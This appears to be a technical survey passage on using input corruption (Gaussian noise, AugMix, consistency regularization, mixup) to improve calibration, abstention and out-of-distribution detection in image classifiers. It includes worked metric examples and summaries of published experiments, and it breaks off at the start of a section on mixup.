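# Input Corruption as an Uncertainty Signal in Deep Networks: Effects on Calibration, Abstention and Out-of-Distribution Detection

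## Calibration, abstention and out-of-distribution detection

Uncertainty estimation in deep learning assigns each output of a neural network a number that indicates how much a user should trust it. Input corruption is a family of techniques for getting this number by randomly changing the input, for instance by adding noise, blurring an image or masking words, either during training or in use. Engineers hope the network's confidence will then be low where its answers are wrong.

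How well input corruption works as an uncertainty signal depends on what the signal is used for. A forecaster wants calibration, meaning that events given a probability of 80% happen 80% of the time. A hospital may only want abstention, also called selective classification, in which doubtful scans go to a doctor. The designer of a wildlife camera may want out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, which gives an alert when the camera sees a kind of animal that was not in the training pictures. All three are called uncertainty, but a method can improve one of them without helping the others, and can even harm them.

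### The top probability as a confidence score

A classifier sorts an input $x$ into one of $K$ classes. The last layer of a deep network computes one real number per class, the logit $z_k$, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to 1:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the first class, and its maximum softmax probability (MSP) is about 0.67.

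The training loss gives a reason to expect the MSP to carry information about errors. Training minimises the average of $-\log p_y(x)$, where $y$ is the correct label. If 60% of the pictures with a certain look show cats and the other 40% show dogs, that average is lowest when the network gives them 0.6 for cat and 0.4 for dog. Probability split between classes, which lowers the MSP, then indicates an input that is hard to classify.

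Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) made the MSP the usual baseline for confidence scores in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They compared the MSP of correct and wrong answers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. Wrong answers had a mean MSP of 66% on CIFAR-100 and 86% on MNIST, so anyone who read the MSP as the probability of being correct would trust the errors far too much. Correct answers still tended to score higher, which made the MSP useful for ranking answers. A randomly chosen correct answer had a higher MSP than a randomly chosen wrong one 87% of the time on CIFAR-100 and 97% on MNIST.

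### Calibration

A model is perfectly calibrated if, among all its predictions with confidence $p$, a share $p$ is correct:

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p$$

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be right. No finite test set holds enough predictions at every exact value of $p$, so researchers sort the $n$ predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

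$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $\text{acc}$ is the share of correct answers in the bin and $\text{conf}$ the mean confidence. Consider ten invented predictions, in order of confidence:

| Prediction | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
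| Correct | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

With bins of width 0.1, the first five predictions share a bin with mean confidence 0.95 and accuracy 0.80, a gap of 0.15. The next three have mean confidence 0.75 and accuracy 0.67, a gap of 0.083. The last two have mean confidence 0.55 and accuracy 0.50, a gap of 0.05. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the predictions gives an ECE of 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.083 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.11.

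The model in the table is overconfident, as Guo and colleagues found many networks of 2017 to be. Their explanation is that a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower its training loss by pushing its probabilities closer to 1. In one of their runs on CIFAR-100, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on the same test data got worse, so the network became more accurate but its probabilities became less reliable. These findings were about networks of that period, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) examined the question again in newer model families.

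### Abstention

A selective classifier pairs the classifier with a confidence score $g(x)$ and a threshold $\tau$. It answers when $g(x) \ge \tau$ and declines otherwise. Write $e_i = 1$ if the prediction on input $i$ is wrong and $e_i = 0$ if it is right. Two quantities then describe the system at a given threshold:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[g(x_i) \ge \tau], \qquad \text{selective risk}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i e_i\,\mathbb{1}[g(x_i) \ge \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[g(x_i) \ge \tau]}$$

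On the ten predictions, a threshold of 0.7 gives a coverage of 80% and a selective risk of 2/8, or 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.9 cuts coverage to 50% but lowers the risk only to 20%, because the system still accepts the error with confidence 0.95. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) compare such a system with an ideal one that accepts every correct answer before any wrong one. With seven correct answers out of ten, the ideal system makes no errors up to a coverage of 70%. They call the difference in accuracy between the two systems at a given coverage the selective classification gap. At 50% coverage, the ideal system's accuracy is 100% and this system's is 80%, so the gap is 20 percentage points.

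To compare methods without fixing a threshold, one can ask how well the score ranks. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(g_{\text{right}} > g_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(g_{\text{right}} = g_{\text{wrong}})$$

The table holds 7 × 3 = 21 such pairs. Two correct predictions outrank the error at 0.95, six outrank the error at 0.72 and all seven outrank the error at 0.52. The correct prediction therefore ranks higher in 15 of the 21 pairs, or 71%.

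AUROC can be misleading when comparing methods that change training, such as corrupting the training inputs. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that each such method produces its own set of errors, so one that adds easily detected errors will raise its AUROC while making the system worse. They therefore recommend the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which averages the selective risk over all coverage levels and so depends on accuracy as well as ranking.

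Two years later Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, a team that also included Jaeger, found fault with the AURC in turn. Selective risk divides by the number of accepted inputs, and at low coverage that number is tiny, so a single confident error weighs enormously. Their replacement, the AUGRC, averages the share of all inputs that the system accepts and gets wrong:

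$$\text{AURC} = \int_0^1 P(\text{wrong} \mid g \ge \tau)\, dP(g \ge \tau), \qquad \text{AUGRC} = \int_0^1 P(\text{wrong},\, g \ge \tau)\, dP(g \ge \tau)$$

For the ten predictions the AURC, averaged over the ten possible cut-offs, is 0.187. For the AUGRC there is a closed form,

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC})\cdot \text{acc}\,(1 - \text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \text{acc})^2,$$

which gives 0.06 + 0.045 = 0.105. Now move the error at 0.95 up two places, to the top of the list. The AURC jumps by 0.15, to 0.337, while the AUGRC rises by 0.02. Move the error at 0.72 up two places instead and the AURC rises by only 0.03, the AUGRC again by 0.02. The choice of metric has consequences outside toy examples. Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and on five of the six the top three changed when they replaced one metric by the other. In a CIFAR-10 comparison where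 the AURC preferred the worse method, the confident errors behind the result were pictures with ambiguous or mistaken labels.

### Why good calibration does not give a good ranking

Suppose a model gives every input a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time. All its predictions fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so its ECE is zero. But every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so its AUROC is 50% and a threshold can only accept everything or nothing. Its AUGRC is 0.10, compared with 0.02 for a perfect ranking at the same accuracy. A model can also rank its answers perfectly and be poorly calibrated. If it gives seven correct answers a confidence of 0.99 and three wrong ones 0.98, its AUROC is 100% but its ECE is 0.287.

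Improving calibration can even worsen the ranking of predictions by confidence. Histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin. On the ten predictions, this yields five scores of 0.80, three of 0.67 and two of 0.50. The ECE falls from 0.11 to zero, measured on the same data used to fit the method, but the AUROC also falls, from 71% to 64%, because all predictions in a bin now have the same confidence. A strictly increasing recalibration preserves the ranking but does not improve it, so at any given coverage the system accepts exactly the same inputs as before.

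Temperature scaling, the remedy that Guo and colleagues favoured, divides all logits by one number $T$, which engineers fit on held-out data. This leaves the predicted class and accuracy unchanged, but it can change how inputs rank by MSP. Suppose that, in a problem with 100 classes, one input has a single close rival 1 logit below the top class and all other classes 20 below, while another input has 99 rivals, each 6 below. Raising $T$ from 1 to 2 changes their MSPs from 0.73 and 0.80 to 0.62 and 0.17, which reverses their order. The effect of temperature scaling on abstention therefore has to be measured. Rabanser and Papernot tested it on CIFAR-100 with three network designs, and each time it lowered the ECE but left the selective classification gap largely unchanged. An input corruption method intended for abstention can close this gap only if its score adds information about which answers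 are wrong.

Rounding can also distort the ranking of confidence scores, because computers often round several very high softmax values to exactly 1, as Jaeger and colleagues noticed, and so create ties. For a vision transformer (a type of image network) on CIFAR-10, computing the softmax in 64-bit instead of the default 32-bit precision raised the AUROC of the MSP from 86% to 95%. If the MSP is computed without enough precision, a new method may outperform it only because of rounding errors.

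### Inputs from outside the training distribution

In OOD detection the detector has to accept inputs that resemble the training data and reject those that do not, whether or not the classifier's answer is right. The AUROC carries over, with in-distribution inputs in the place of the correct predictions and OOD inputs in the place of the wrong ones. A second common measure fixes the threshold $\tau_{95}$ at which the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs and asks how many OOD inputs slip through:

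$$\text{FPR95} = P\bigl(g(x_{\text{OOD}}) \ge \tau_{95}\bigr)$$

If 95 of 100 familiar pictures score at least 0.4, and 60 of 100 unfamiliar ones do so as well, FPR95 is 60%.

An input can be unfamiliar in different ways. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, $P_{\text{train}}(x) \ne P_{\text{test}}(x)$, while the relation between input and label, $P(y \mid x)$, stays fixed. Fog over a road scene is an example. Semantic shift means that the test classes do not overlap with the training classes. Jaeger and colleagues illustrate the range with a classifier for apes and bears. An ape of a breed missing from training is a covariate shift. A meerkat is a new class in a familiar kind of picture (near-OOD). A photographed house number is a new class from an entirely different context (far-OOD).

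Uncertainty in a prediction can be aleatoric or epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input, such as a pen stroke halfway between a 1 and a 7, and remains however many digits the network has seen. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data and would shrink with more data. The MSP can reflect ambiguity because the network can split its probability between 1 and 7, but it has no such way to reflect a lack of training data. The probabilities must sum to 1 over the known classes even when the input belongs to none of them, and ordinary training doesn't determine how they divide in that case. This is why a digit classifier can give random noise a mean top probability of 91%, as Hendrycks and Gimpel report.

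One way to tell ambiguous inputs from missing knowledge is to run the network several times with random variation inside it. If every run returns 50/50, the input is ambiguous. If half the runs return a confident "cat" and the other half a confident "dog", the cause should be missing knowledge. Jaeger and colleagues found only partial support for this. Average ambiguity was generally the better measure on familiar data, but disagreement between runs was not the better measure on shifted data. On wildlife photographs of classes absent from training, disagreement did worse, with an AURC of 0.218 against 0.175. The distinction is sound in theory, but a score named after one kind of uncertainty may respond to both.

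### What to do with a blurred cat

When a classifier with "cat" among its classes receives a badly blurred photograph of a cat, the right response depends on the task. A system that can abstain should answer if the network predicts "cat" and decline if it predicts "fox". A detector of new classes should accept the photograph in both cases, because cats are a known class. A system that checks for a dirty camera lens should raise an alarm in both cases. Calibration is assessed over many predictions, so if accuracy on blurred photographs falls from 90% to 60%, mean confidence on them should also fall to 60%.

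No single score can satisfy all of these requirements with one threshold, and benchmarks prioritize different ones. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *What classifiers know what they don't?*, note that earlier work created OOD data by adding noise or blur to pictures of known classes. They instead use 266 classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, for training and another 266 as unknown classes. Jaeger and colleagues object to the usual scoring of OOD detection because it rewards accepting familiar inputs that the classifier gets wrong. This objection is fair when the goal is to catch errors, but it doesn't apply when the goal is to collect pictures of new species.

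Yang and colleagues show how easily a detector can confuse an altered image of a known class with an image of a new class. When they zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, a class the network had learned, the prediction did not change. But the picture's rank against the scores of images from new classes fell by 38.4% under one recent detector and by 39.6% under another. Both detectors had moved closer to rejecting a correct prediction, which is a problem for a user who wants answers.

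### Three roles for a corrupted input

The same blur can enter a system in three ways, and each gives the network a different lesson or none.

- **A training input that keeps its label.** Engineers blur a cat and train on the blurred picture with the label "cat". The network learns to ignore the change, and one hopes that it also learns more moderate probabilities where the blur has destroyed evidence.
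- **A training input that stands for the unfamiliar.** Here the picture is so damaged, or so purely noise, that no class fits, and the training target is low confidence, for example a probability of $1/K$ for every class.
- **A probe at test time.** Training can stay as it was. The system makes $A$ corrupted copies $x_1, \dots, x_A$ of the input it has to judge and compares the outputs. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz include a simple version, the top class probability after averaging, $\max_c \frac{1}{A}\sum_a p_c(x_a)$. If one copy comes back as 0.9 cat and 0.1 dog and the other as 0.1 cat and 0.9 dog, each is confident alone and the average is 0.5. A divergence signal measures the disagreement itself.

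Some methods straddle these roles. Mixup, for instance, blends two training pictures and blends their labels in the same proportion.

The roles of input corruption can also conflict. Labeling heavily blurred cats as both "cat" and "no class" in the same training run gives the network contradictory targets, so developers must choose the blur strength at which the target changes from one to the other. A network trained to return the same answer for sharp and blurred cats should also change its output less when the system blurs a test picture, which may leave a blur probe with little to detect.

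## Training on corrupted inputs with unchanged labels

The plainest way to use corruption in training is to damage the input and leave the label alone. With additive Gaussian noise, one training step runs like this:

1. Take a batch of training pictures $x$ with their labels $y$.
2. For every pixel value, draw a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, and add it. Call the noise $\varepsilon$.
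3. Run the network on the noisy pictures and compute the usual loss, $-\log p_y(x+\varepsilon)$, against the original labels.
4. Adjust the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this loss.

Step 2 draws fresh noise each time a picture comes up, so after 200 passes through the data the network has trained on 200 versions of each picture. *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) gives the intuition that the noise smears out each data point and makes it hard for the network to fit individual points precisely. Whether training with noise makes the network less confident depends on the loss function and the strength of the noise, and for weak noise one can derive the answer analytically.

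### What weak noise adds to the loss

Write $\ell(x)$ for the loss on one input with its label held fixed. Near $x$, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

$$\ell(x+\varepsilon) \approx \ell(x) + \varepsilon^\top \nabla \ell(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^\top H(x)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\nabla\ell$ holds the slopes of the loss in each pixel and $H$ its second derivatives. Now average over the noise. The middle term disappears, because positive and negative values of $\varepsilon$ cancel. In the last term the products of noise on two different pixels also average to zero, which leaves only the squares, each with mean $\sigma^2$:

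$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\,\ell(x+\varepsilon) \approx \ell(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\,H(x)$$

The trace $\mathrm{Tr}\,H$ is the sum of the second derivatives, one per pixel. Suppose the loss is 0.5 at a training input and 0.3 and 0.9 one step to either side. The two noisy versions average 0.6, and the extra 0.1 comes entirely from the upward curvature of the loss. Training with weak noise therefore amounts to training on clean inputs with a penalty on curvature.

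Bishop worked out this penalty for the squared error $\frac12(f(x)-t)^2$, where $f$ is the network's output and $t$ the target. Its second derivative in one input is $(f')^2 + (f-t)f''$, and the second part could be negative, which would make it a poor penalty. Bishop showed that it drops out. At the minimum of the loss the output lies close to the average target for that input, so $f-t$ averages to something of order $\sigma^2$, and multiplied by the $\sigma^2$ in front it is negligible. With several outputs $f_k$, what remains is

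$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_k \lVert \nabla_x f_k(x)\rVert^2 ,$$

a penalty on steep outputs of the kind that mathematicians call Tikhonov regularization. The argument assumes weak noise, a large data set and a network flexible enough to come close to the average target. Under those assumptions the network can lower the penalty only by letting its outputs change more slowly from one input to the next. Where $f$ stands for the probability of a class, this means a more gradual passage from "cat" to "dog", with more inputs at middling probabilities.

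Most classifiers train with cross-entropy, the loss in step 3, and here the conclusion is different. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, derive the leading term for a softmax classifier with noise at every layer. For noise at the input alone it is

$$R(x) = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\!\left[J^\top\bigl(\mathrm{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top\bigr)J\right],$$

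where $J$ is the table of slopes $\partial z_k/\partial x_i$ of each logit in each pixel, $p$ is the vector of class probabilities, and $\mathrm{diag}(p)$ is the matrix with $p$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The exact second derivative also contains $\sum_k (p_k - y_k)\nabla^2 z_k$, with $y_k$ equal to 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. That part is zero where the logits are linear in the input, and by Bishop's argument it averages out when the probabilities match the label frequencies. Camuto and colleagues also checked how much of the effect of noise the leading term captures. In six-layer networks on CIFAR-10 it outweighed everything they had left out, both before training and over the first 100 steps. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, networks trained without noise but with $R$ added to the loss followed nearly the same test loss as networks trained with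 noise.

For each pixel, the corresponding diagonal entry of $J^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top)J$ is the variance of the logit slopes when a class is drawn at random with probabilities $p$. With two classes, this is $p(1-p)$ times the squared slope of the difference between the logits. Bishop's cross-entropy result, for networks with one sigmoid output per class, takes the same form when written in terms of logits. The factor $p(1-p)$ falls from 0.25 at $p=0.5$, where the prediction is most uncertain, to 0.09 at $p=0.9$ and about 0.01 at $p=0.99$.

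A network can therefore shrink the penalty either by flattening its logits or by becoming more confident without changing their slopes. For a classifier with logit difference $wx$ and a training input at $x=1$, the penalty divided by $\sigma^2/2$ is 0.20 for $w=1$, 0.42 for $w=2$, 0.28 for $w=4$ and 0.02 for $w=8$. Beyond a slope of about 2.4, a steeper logit lowers both the penalty and the clean loss, so both terms push the network towards higher confidence, and weak noise need not make a cross-entropy classifier less confident.

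### Two classes on a line

Taken literally, the formula for weak noise would let $w$ grow forever in that last example. Real noise stops it, because some noisy inputs land among those of the other class. The smallest case that shows this has one training point per class, at $x=+1$ and $x=-1$, and noise of standard deviation $s$. The probabilities that minimize the expected cross-entropy are the true ones for the noisy data, and Bayes' rule gives

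$$p(+1\mid x) = \frac{e^{-(x-1)^2/2s^2}}{e^{-(x-1)^2/2s^2}+e^{-(x+1)^2/2s^2}} = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{2x}{s^2}\right), \qquad \mathrm{sigmoid}(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}.$$

| Noise $s$ | Noisy inputs that cross zero | Confidence at $x=1$ | Confidence at $x=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.9997 | above 0.9999 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.88 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.62 | 0.82 |

Confidence at the training point falls noticeably only once the noise is strong enough to mix the two classes. At $s=1$ the model is perfectly calibrated on noisy inputs. On the two clean training points it is always correct but only 0.88 confident, so its ECE is 0.12, this time because of underconfidence. Noise training calibrates a model for inputs with that noise, which does not guarantee calibration on clean inputs.

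In the last column, the model is more confident at $x=3$, well outside the training data, than at the training point itself. With $s=1$, the noisy training inputs are densest at $x=0$, where the confidence is 0.5, and about nine times less dense at $x=3$, where it is 0.998. Confidence here measures distance from the class boundary, regardless of how familiar the input is. The same holds with more training points per class. Far from all the data, the nearest points of each class determine the logits, and confidence still climbs towards 1 in almost every direction.

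### AugMix

Images can change in many ways besides independent noise on each pixel, and a network can learn only the corruption it trains on. Earlier studies found that networks trained on one type of blur or noise often failed on others. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) responded with a procedure that hardly ever produces the same alteration twice.

The procedure starts from a library of simple operations, such as rotating, shearing or shifting the picture and reducing the number of colour levels. It builds three chains, each of one to three randomly chosen operations at random strengths, and applies each chain to the original picture. It then averages the three results pixel by pixel with random weights and blends this average with the original in a random proportion. The blending helps keep the label correct, because a long chain of operations can distort a picture beyond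 recognition, while a mixture that contains some of the original usually shows the same object. The label can still be wrong, and Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a bird that looks like another species after a change of colours.

Each training picture $x$ yields two such mixtures, $x'$ and $x''$, and the loss is

$$-\log p_y(x) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\bigl(p(x),\,p(x'),\,p(x'')\bigr).$$

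The first term compares only the clean picture with the label. The second is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the three predictions disagree. It is the mean of the three Kullback–Leibler divergences $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,M)=\sum_k p_k\log(p_k/M_k)$, where $M$ is the average of the three probability vectors. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on the clean picture and 0.6 and 0.3 on the other two versions, with the rest on "dog", then $M$ is 0.6 and 0.4 and the divergence is 0.14. With the weight $\lambda=12$ from the method's original implementation, this adds 1.6 to the loss, far more than the 0.1 that the first term adds.

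The consistency term favours no particular level of confidence, since the divergence is zero whether the network gives all three versions the same prediction at 0.99 or at 0.6. It can lower confidence indirectly on clean pictures whose altered versions the network cannot classify with the same certainty, because the predictions are then easiest to bring together at an intermediate confidence.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested AugMix on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, which apply 15 types of noise, blur, weather and digital corruption to ordinary test images at five strengths. To keep these corruptions new to the network, they excluded similar operations, such as changes in contrast or brightness, from the training library. They measured calibration by root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error, which is similar to ECE but squares the gap in each bin and so gives large gaps more weight. AugMix lowered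 the average calibration error across four network architectures from 5.7% to 3.6% on clean CIFAR-10 and from 23.0% to 8.5% on CIFAR-10-C. On ImageNet-C, the calibration error stayed nearly constant as the corruption grew stronger, although the network made more mistakes.

Accuracy also rose, so it is hard to say how much of this improvement came from a change in confidence. The error rate on corrupted CIFAR-10 fell from 29.0% to 12.5%. If an overconfident network gains 16 points of accuracy and its confidence stays the same, the average gap between the two shrinks by 16 points, which is more than the improvement Hendrycks and colleagues measured. They measured how much each component of the method contributed only for the error rate. With one architecture, random chains alone cut the error on corrupted CIFAR-10 from 26.9% to 17.0%, adding mixing lowered it to 13.1%, and adding the consistency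 term lowered it to 11.2%.

### Consistency under Gaussian noise

A consistency term can also go with plain Gaussian noise, and this pairing makes it possible to compare the term with ordinary noise training directly. In Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis (2021), in *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, the network learns the label from the clean picture only. For each picture the method draws a noise level $\sigma$ uniformly between 0 and a maximum $\sigma_{\max}$, then draws the noise itself, and adds a penalty for any difference between the clean and the noisy prediction:

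$$-\log p_y(x) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\sigma,\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(x)\,\|\,p(x+\varepsilon)\bigr)$$

The random noise level is meant to keep the network from adapting to one strength. For weak noise, Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis reduce the expected consistency term to $\frac{\sigma_{\max}^2}{6}\mathrm{Tr}\,G$, where $G$ is the Fisher information matrix, a measure of how fast the predicted distribution changes with the input. In terms of the logits, $G$ equals $J^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top)J$, the same matrix as in the penalty of Camuto and colleagues, so a network can also reduce the consistency term by becoming more confident. Under strong noise, ordinary noise training still trains the network to predict the correct label when the picture is illegible, whereas the consistency term only trains it to match its clean prediction.

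One version in the experiments omitted the consistency term and trained directly on noisy pictures with their labels. The table gives the ECE in percent for ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on clean test pictures and on pictures with three kinds of noise not used in training (impulse, shot and speckle).

| Training | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 noisy | CIFAR-100 clean | CIFAR-100 noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
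| Standard | 3.3 | 29.3 | 7.0 | 31.5 |
| Noisy pictures with labels | 4.2 | 5.0 | 10.3 | 10.8 |
| Noise consistency | 3.1 | 3.9 | 5.4 | 7.8 |
| AugMix | 1.0 | 4.8 | 2.1 | 15.7 |

Both forms of noise training cut the ECE on noisy images by two thirds or more. On clean images, ordinary noise training made calibration worse by increasing overconfidence, which the cross-entropy analysis allows for. On CIFAR-100, a separate measure of overconfidence rose from 5.7% to 7.5%, because clean accuracy fell from 76% to 68% and the network's confidence did not fall enough to match. The consistency version lost three points of accuracy but was slightly better calibrated than standard training.

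The three test noises resemble the Gaussian noise used in training, so the noisy columns show the method at its best. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis also tested two other network designs on the full range of corruptions, including blur and weather. With a DenseNet on CIFAR-10, noise consistency cut the RMS calibration error from 20.7% to 10.6%, but AugMix cut it to 2.5%. With a wider ResNet on CIFAR-100, noise consistency did better, with an error of 4.7% against 10.1% for AugMix and 11.7% for standard training. Adding both penalties to the loss gave errors between 2.6% and 5.5% in all four pairings of design and data set, so using both is more consistent than using either alone. The researchers chose the best checkpoint from each training run by its accuracy on the clean test set, when they should have used separate data.

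### Twelve kinds of noise under equal tuning

Someone who proposes a method usually tunes it with more care than its rivals. Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating Noise*, gave every method the same tuning budget and covered noise in every part of training:

- in the input: Gaussian noise, AugMix, random crops and flips ("weak augmentation"), and ODS, which shifts an input in a direction that depends on the network's own prediction
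- in the labels, or in inputs and labels together: label smoothing and two forms of mixup
- inside the network: dropout, which switches off random units; DropConnect, which does the same to connections; and Gaussian noise on activations, on weights or on the gradients that update them
- in the finished weights: shrinking them from time to time and adding noise

The image classification experiments used SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Twelve of the methods apply to image classification. Two other tasks involved predicting a number, either a person's age from their face or the angle by which a picture had been rotated. The experiments also used ten small data tables, on subjects such as wine and yachts, and two collections of texts.

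For each data set, the team first tuned the learning rate and weight decay of a network without noise, and kept those settings. It then ran 50 trials for each noise method, all on one random seed, to tune that method's own settings. The team chose the settings with the lowest average $-\log p_y$ on clean validation data, a measure that rewards both accuracy and sensible probabilities. Finally, it did three full training runs with the chosen settings, each with a different seed, and averaged the results. The corrupted test sets contained 19 types of corruption at five strengths.

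These are the values of ECE in percent, on clean and then on corrupted test pictures, for the methods that alter only the input:

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 13.1 / 15.6 | 4.0 / 16.4 | 5.8 / 7.4 | 16.4 / 10.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 13.2 / 15.7 | 4.2 / 16.7 | 5.4 / 7.7 | 16.0 / 10.2 |
| ODS | 13.0 / 15.4 | 4.3 / 15.4 | 5.9 / 7.5 | 27.0 / 28.2 |
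| Crops and flips | 6.4 / 7.9 | 1.9 / 15.9 | 4.8 / 13.3 | 6.5 / 11.5 |
| AugMix | 4.8 / 6.0 | 1.2 / 6.3 | 4.4 / 11.4 | 4.9 / 15.8 |
| AugMix with crops and flips | 1.8 / 2.8 | 1.3 / 6.9 | 6.2 / 14.2 | 4.0 / 15.7 |

Gaussian noise on the input had almost no effect, and the tuning explains much of this. The search capped the standard deviation at 0.1, and tuning on clean validation data does not favour strong noise. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about noise strong enough to blur the classes into each other. The ODS result on TinyImageNet varied wildly between seeds and is even weaker evidence. Noise on the activations raised the ECE on CIFAR-10 from 4.0% to 5.5% on clean images and from 16.4% to 18.8% on corrupted ones. Camuto and colleagues had reported well-calibrated classifiers from noise throughout the network, but that benefit did not appear under this tuning procedure.

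AugMix improved calibration on clean images in all four data sets. On corrupted images, it cut the ECE by more than half on SVHN and CIFAR-10 but raised it on CIFAR-100, from 7.4% to 11.4%, and on TinyImageNet, from 10.1% to 15.8%. Accuracy rose throughout, even where calibration got worse. On corrupted TinyImageNet, for instance, the error rate fell from 76% to 62%. ECE measures the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy but not its direction, so it may overstate how well the network trained without AugMix handles corruption. That network's ECE on TinyImageNet fell when corruption raised its error rate from 54% to 76%, as would happen if it had been underconfident on clean images.

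This differs from the results of Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis, where AugMix halved the ECE on noisy CIFAR-100 images and, with a DenseNet, cut the RMS calibration error over all corruptions from 28.6% to 2.7%. The most likely reason is that the two teams started from different networks. The baseline of Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis, already trained with crops and flips, reached about 75% accuracy and was severely overconfident on corrupted images. The network trained without noise by Ferianc and colleagues reached only 55% accuracy and had a calibration error of 7.4% under corruption, so AugMix had little overconfidence to remove. The training settings also matter. When Ferianc and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100 with settings they had tuned for CIFAR-10, AugMix lowered the ECE on corrupted images from 10.7% to 8.9%.

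Outside image classification, other kinds of noise did better. Dropout and label smoothing were among the best for text. For classification on tabular data, nearly every kind of noise improved ECE, and shrinking and perturbing the weights improved it most. For regression on tabular data, Gaussian input noise was among the most useful methods. On classification tasks, pairs of methods usually beat single methods, and pairs also beat triples.

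Ferianc and colleagues measured how safely a practitioner can use clean data to choose a method for corrupted data. They used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the same methods. It is 1 if both rankings put every pair in the same order and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. Between clean and corrupted images, tau averaged 0.86 for error rate across the four image data sets but only 0.50 for ECE. The ECE figure means that about one pair of methods in four changed order. On TinyImageNet, tau for ECE was 0.12, which is close to no relation.

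Ferianc and colleagues also asked whether AugMix does well on corrupted images merely because its operations resemble the test corruptions. Hendrycks and colleagues had removed the obvious overlaps, but some similarity could remain. Ferianc and colleagues therefore tested the TinyImageNet networks on black-and-white sketches of the same 200 classes, a change that no AugMix operation imitates. AugMix still lowered the error rate from 89.6% to 83.1% and ranked fourth of 17 settings, much as it had on corrupted photographs, so overlap cannot fully explain its accuracy gains. But its ECE on sketches was 20.1%, compared with 8.7% without noise and 7.5% with Gaussian input noise. Between clean photographs and sketches, tau for ECE was −0.40, meaning that the methods best calibrated on the original test set tended to be the worst calibrated on sketches.

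## Mixed inputs, softened labels and ensembles

Noise training and AugMix keep the label "cat" however much damage they do to the picture. Mixup changes the label along with the picture. It takes two training examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and $(x_j, y_j)$, draws a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and trains the network on

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j,$$

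where $y$ is a vector with 1 for the labelled class and 0 for every other class. Take a cat, a dog and $\lambda = 0.7$. Every pixel of the new picture is 0.7 times the cat's pixel plus 0.3 times the dog's. If the classes are cat, dog and fox, the target is

$$0.7\,(1,0,0) + 0.3\,(0,1,0) = (0.7,\ 0.3,\ 0).$$

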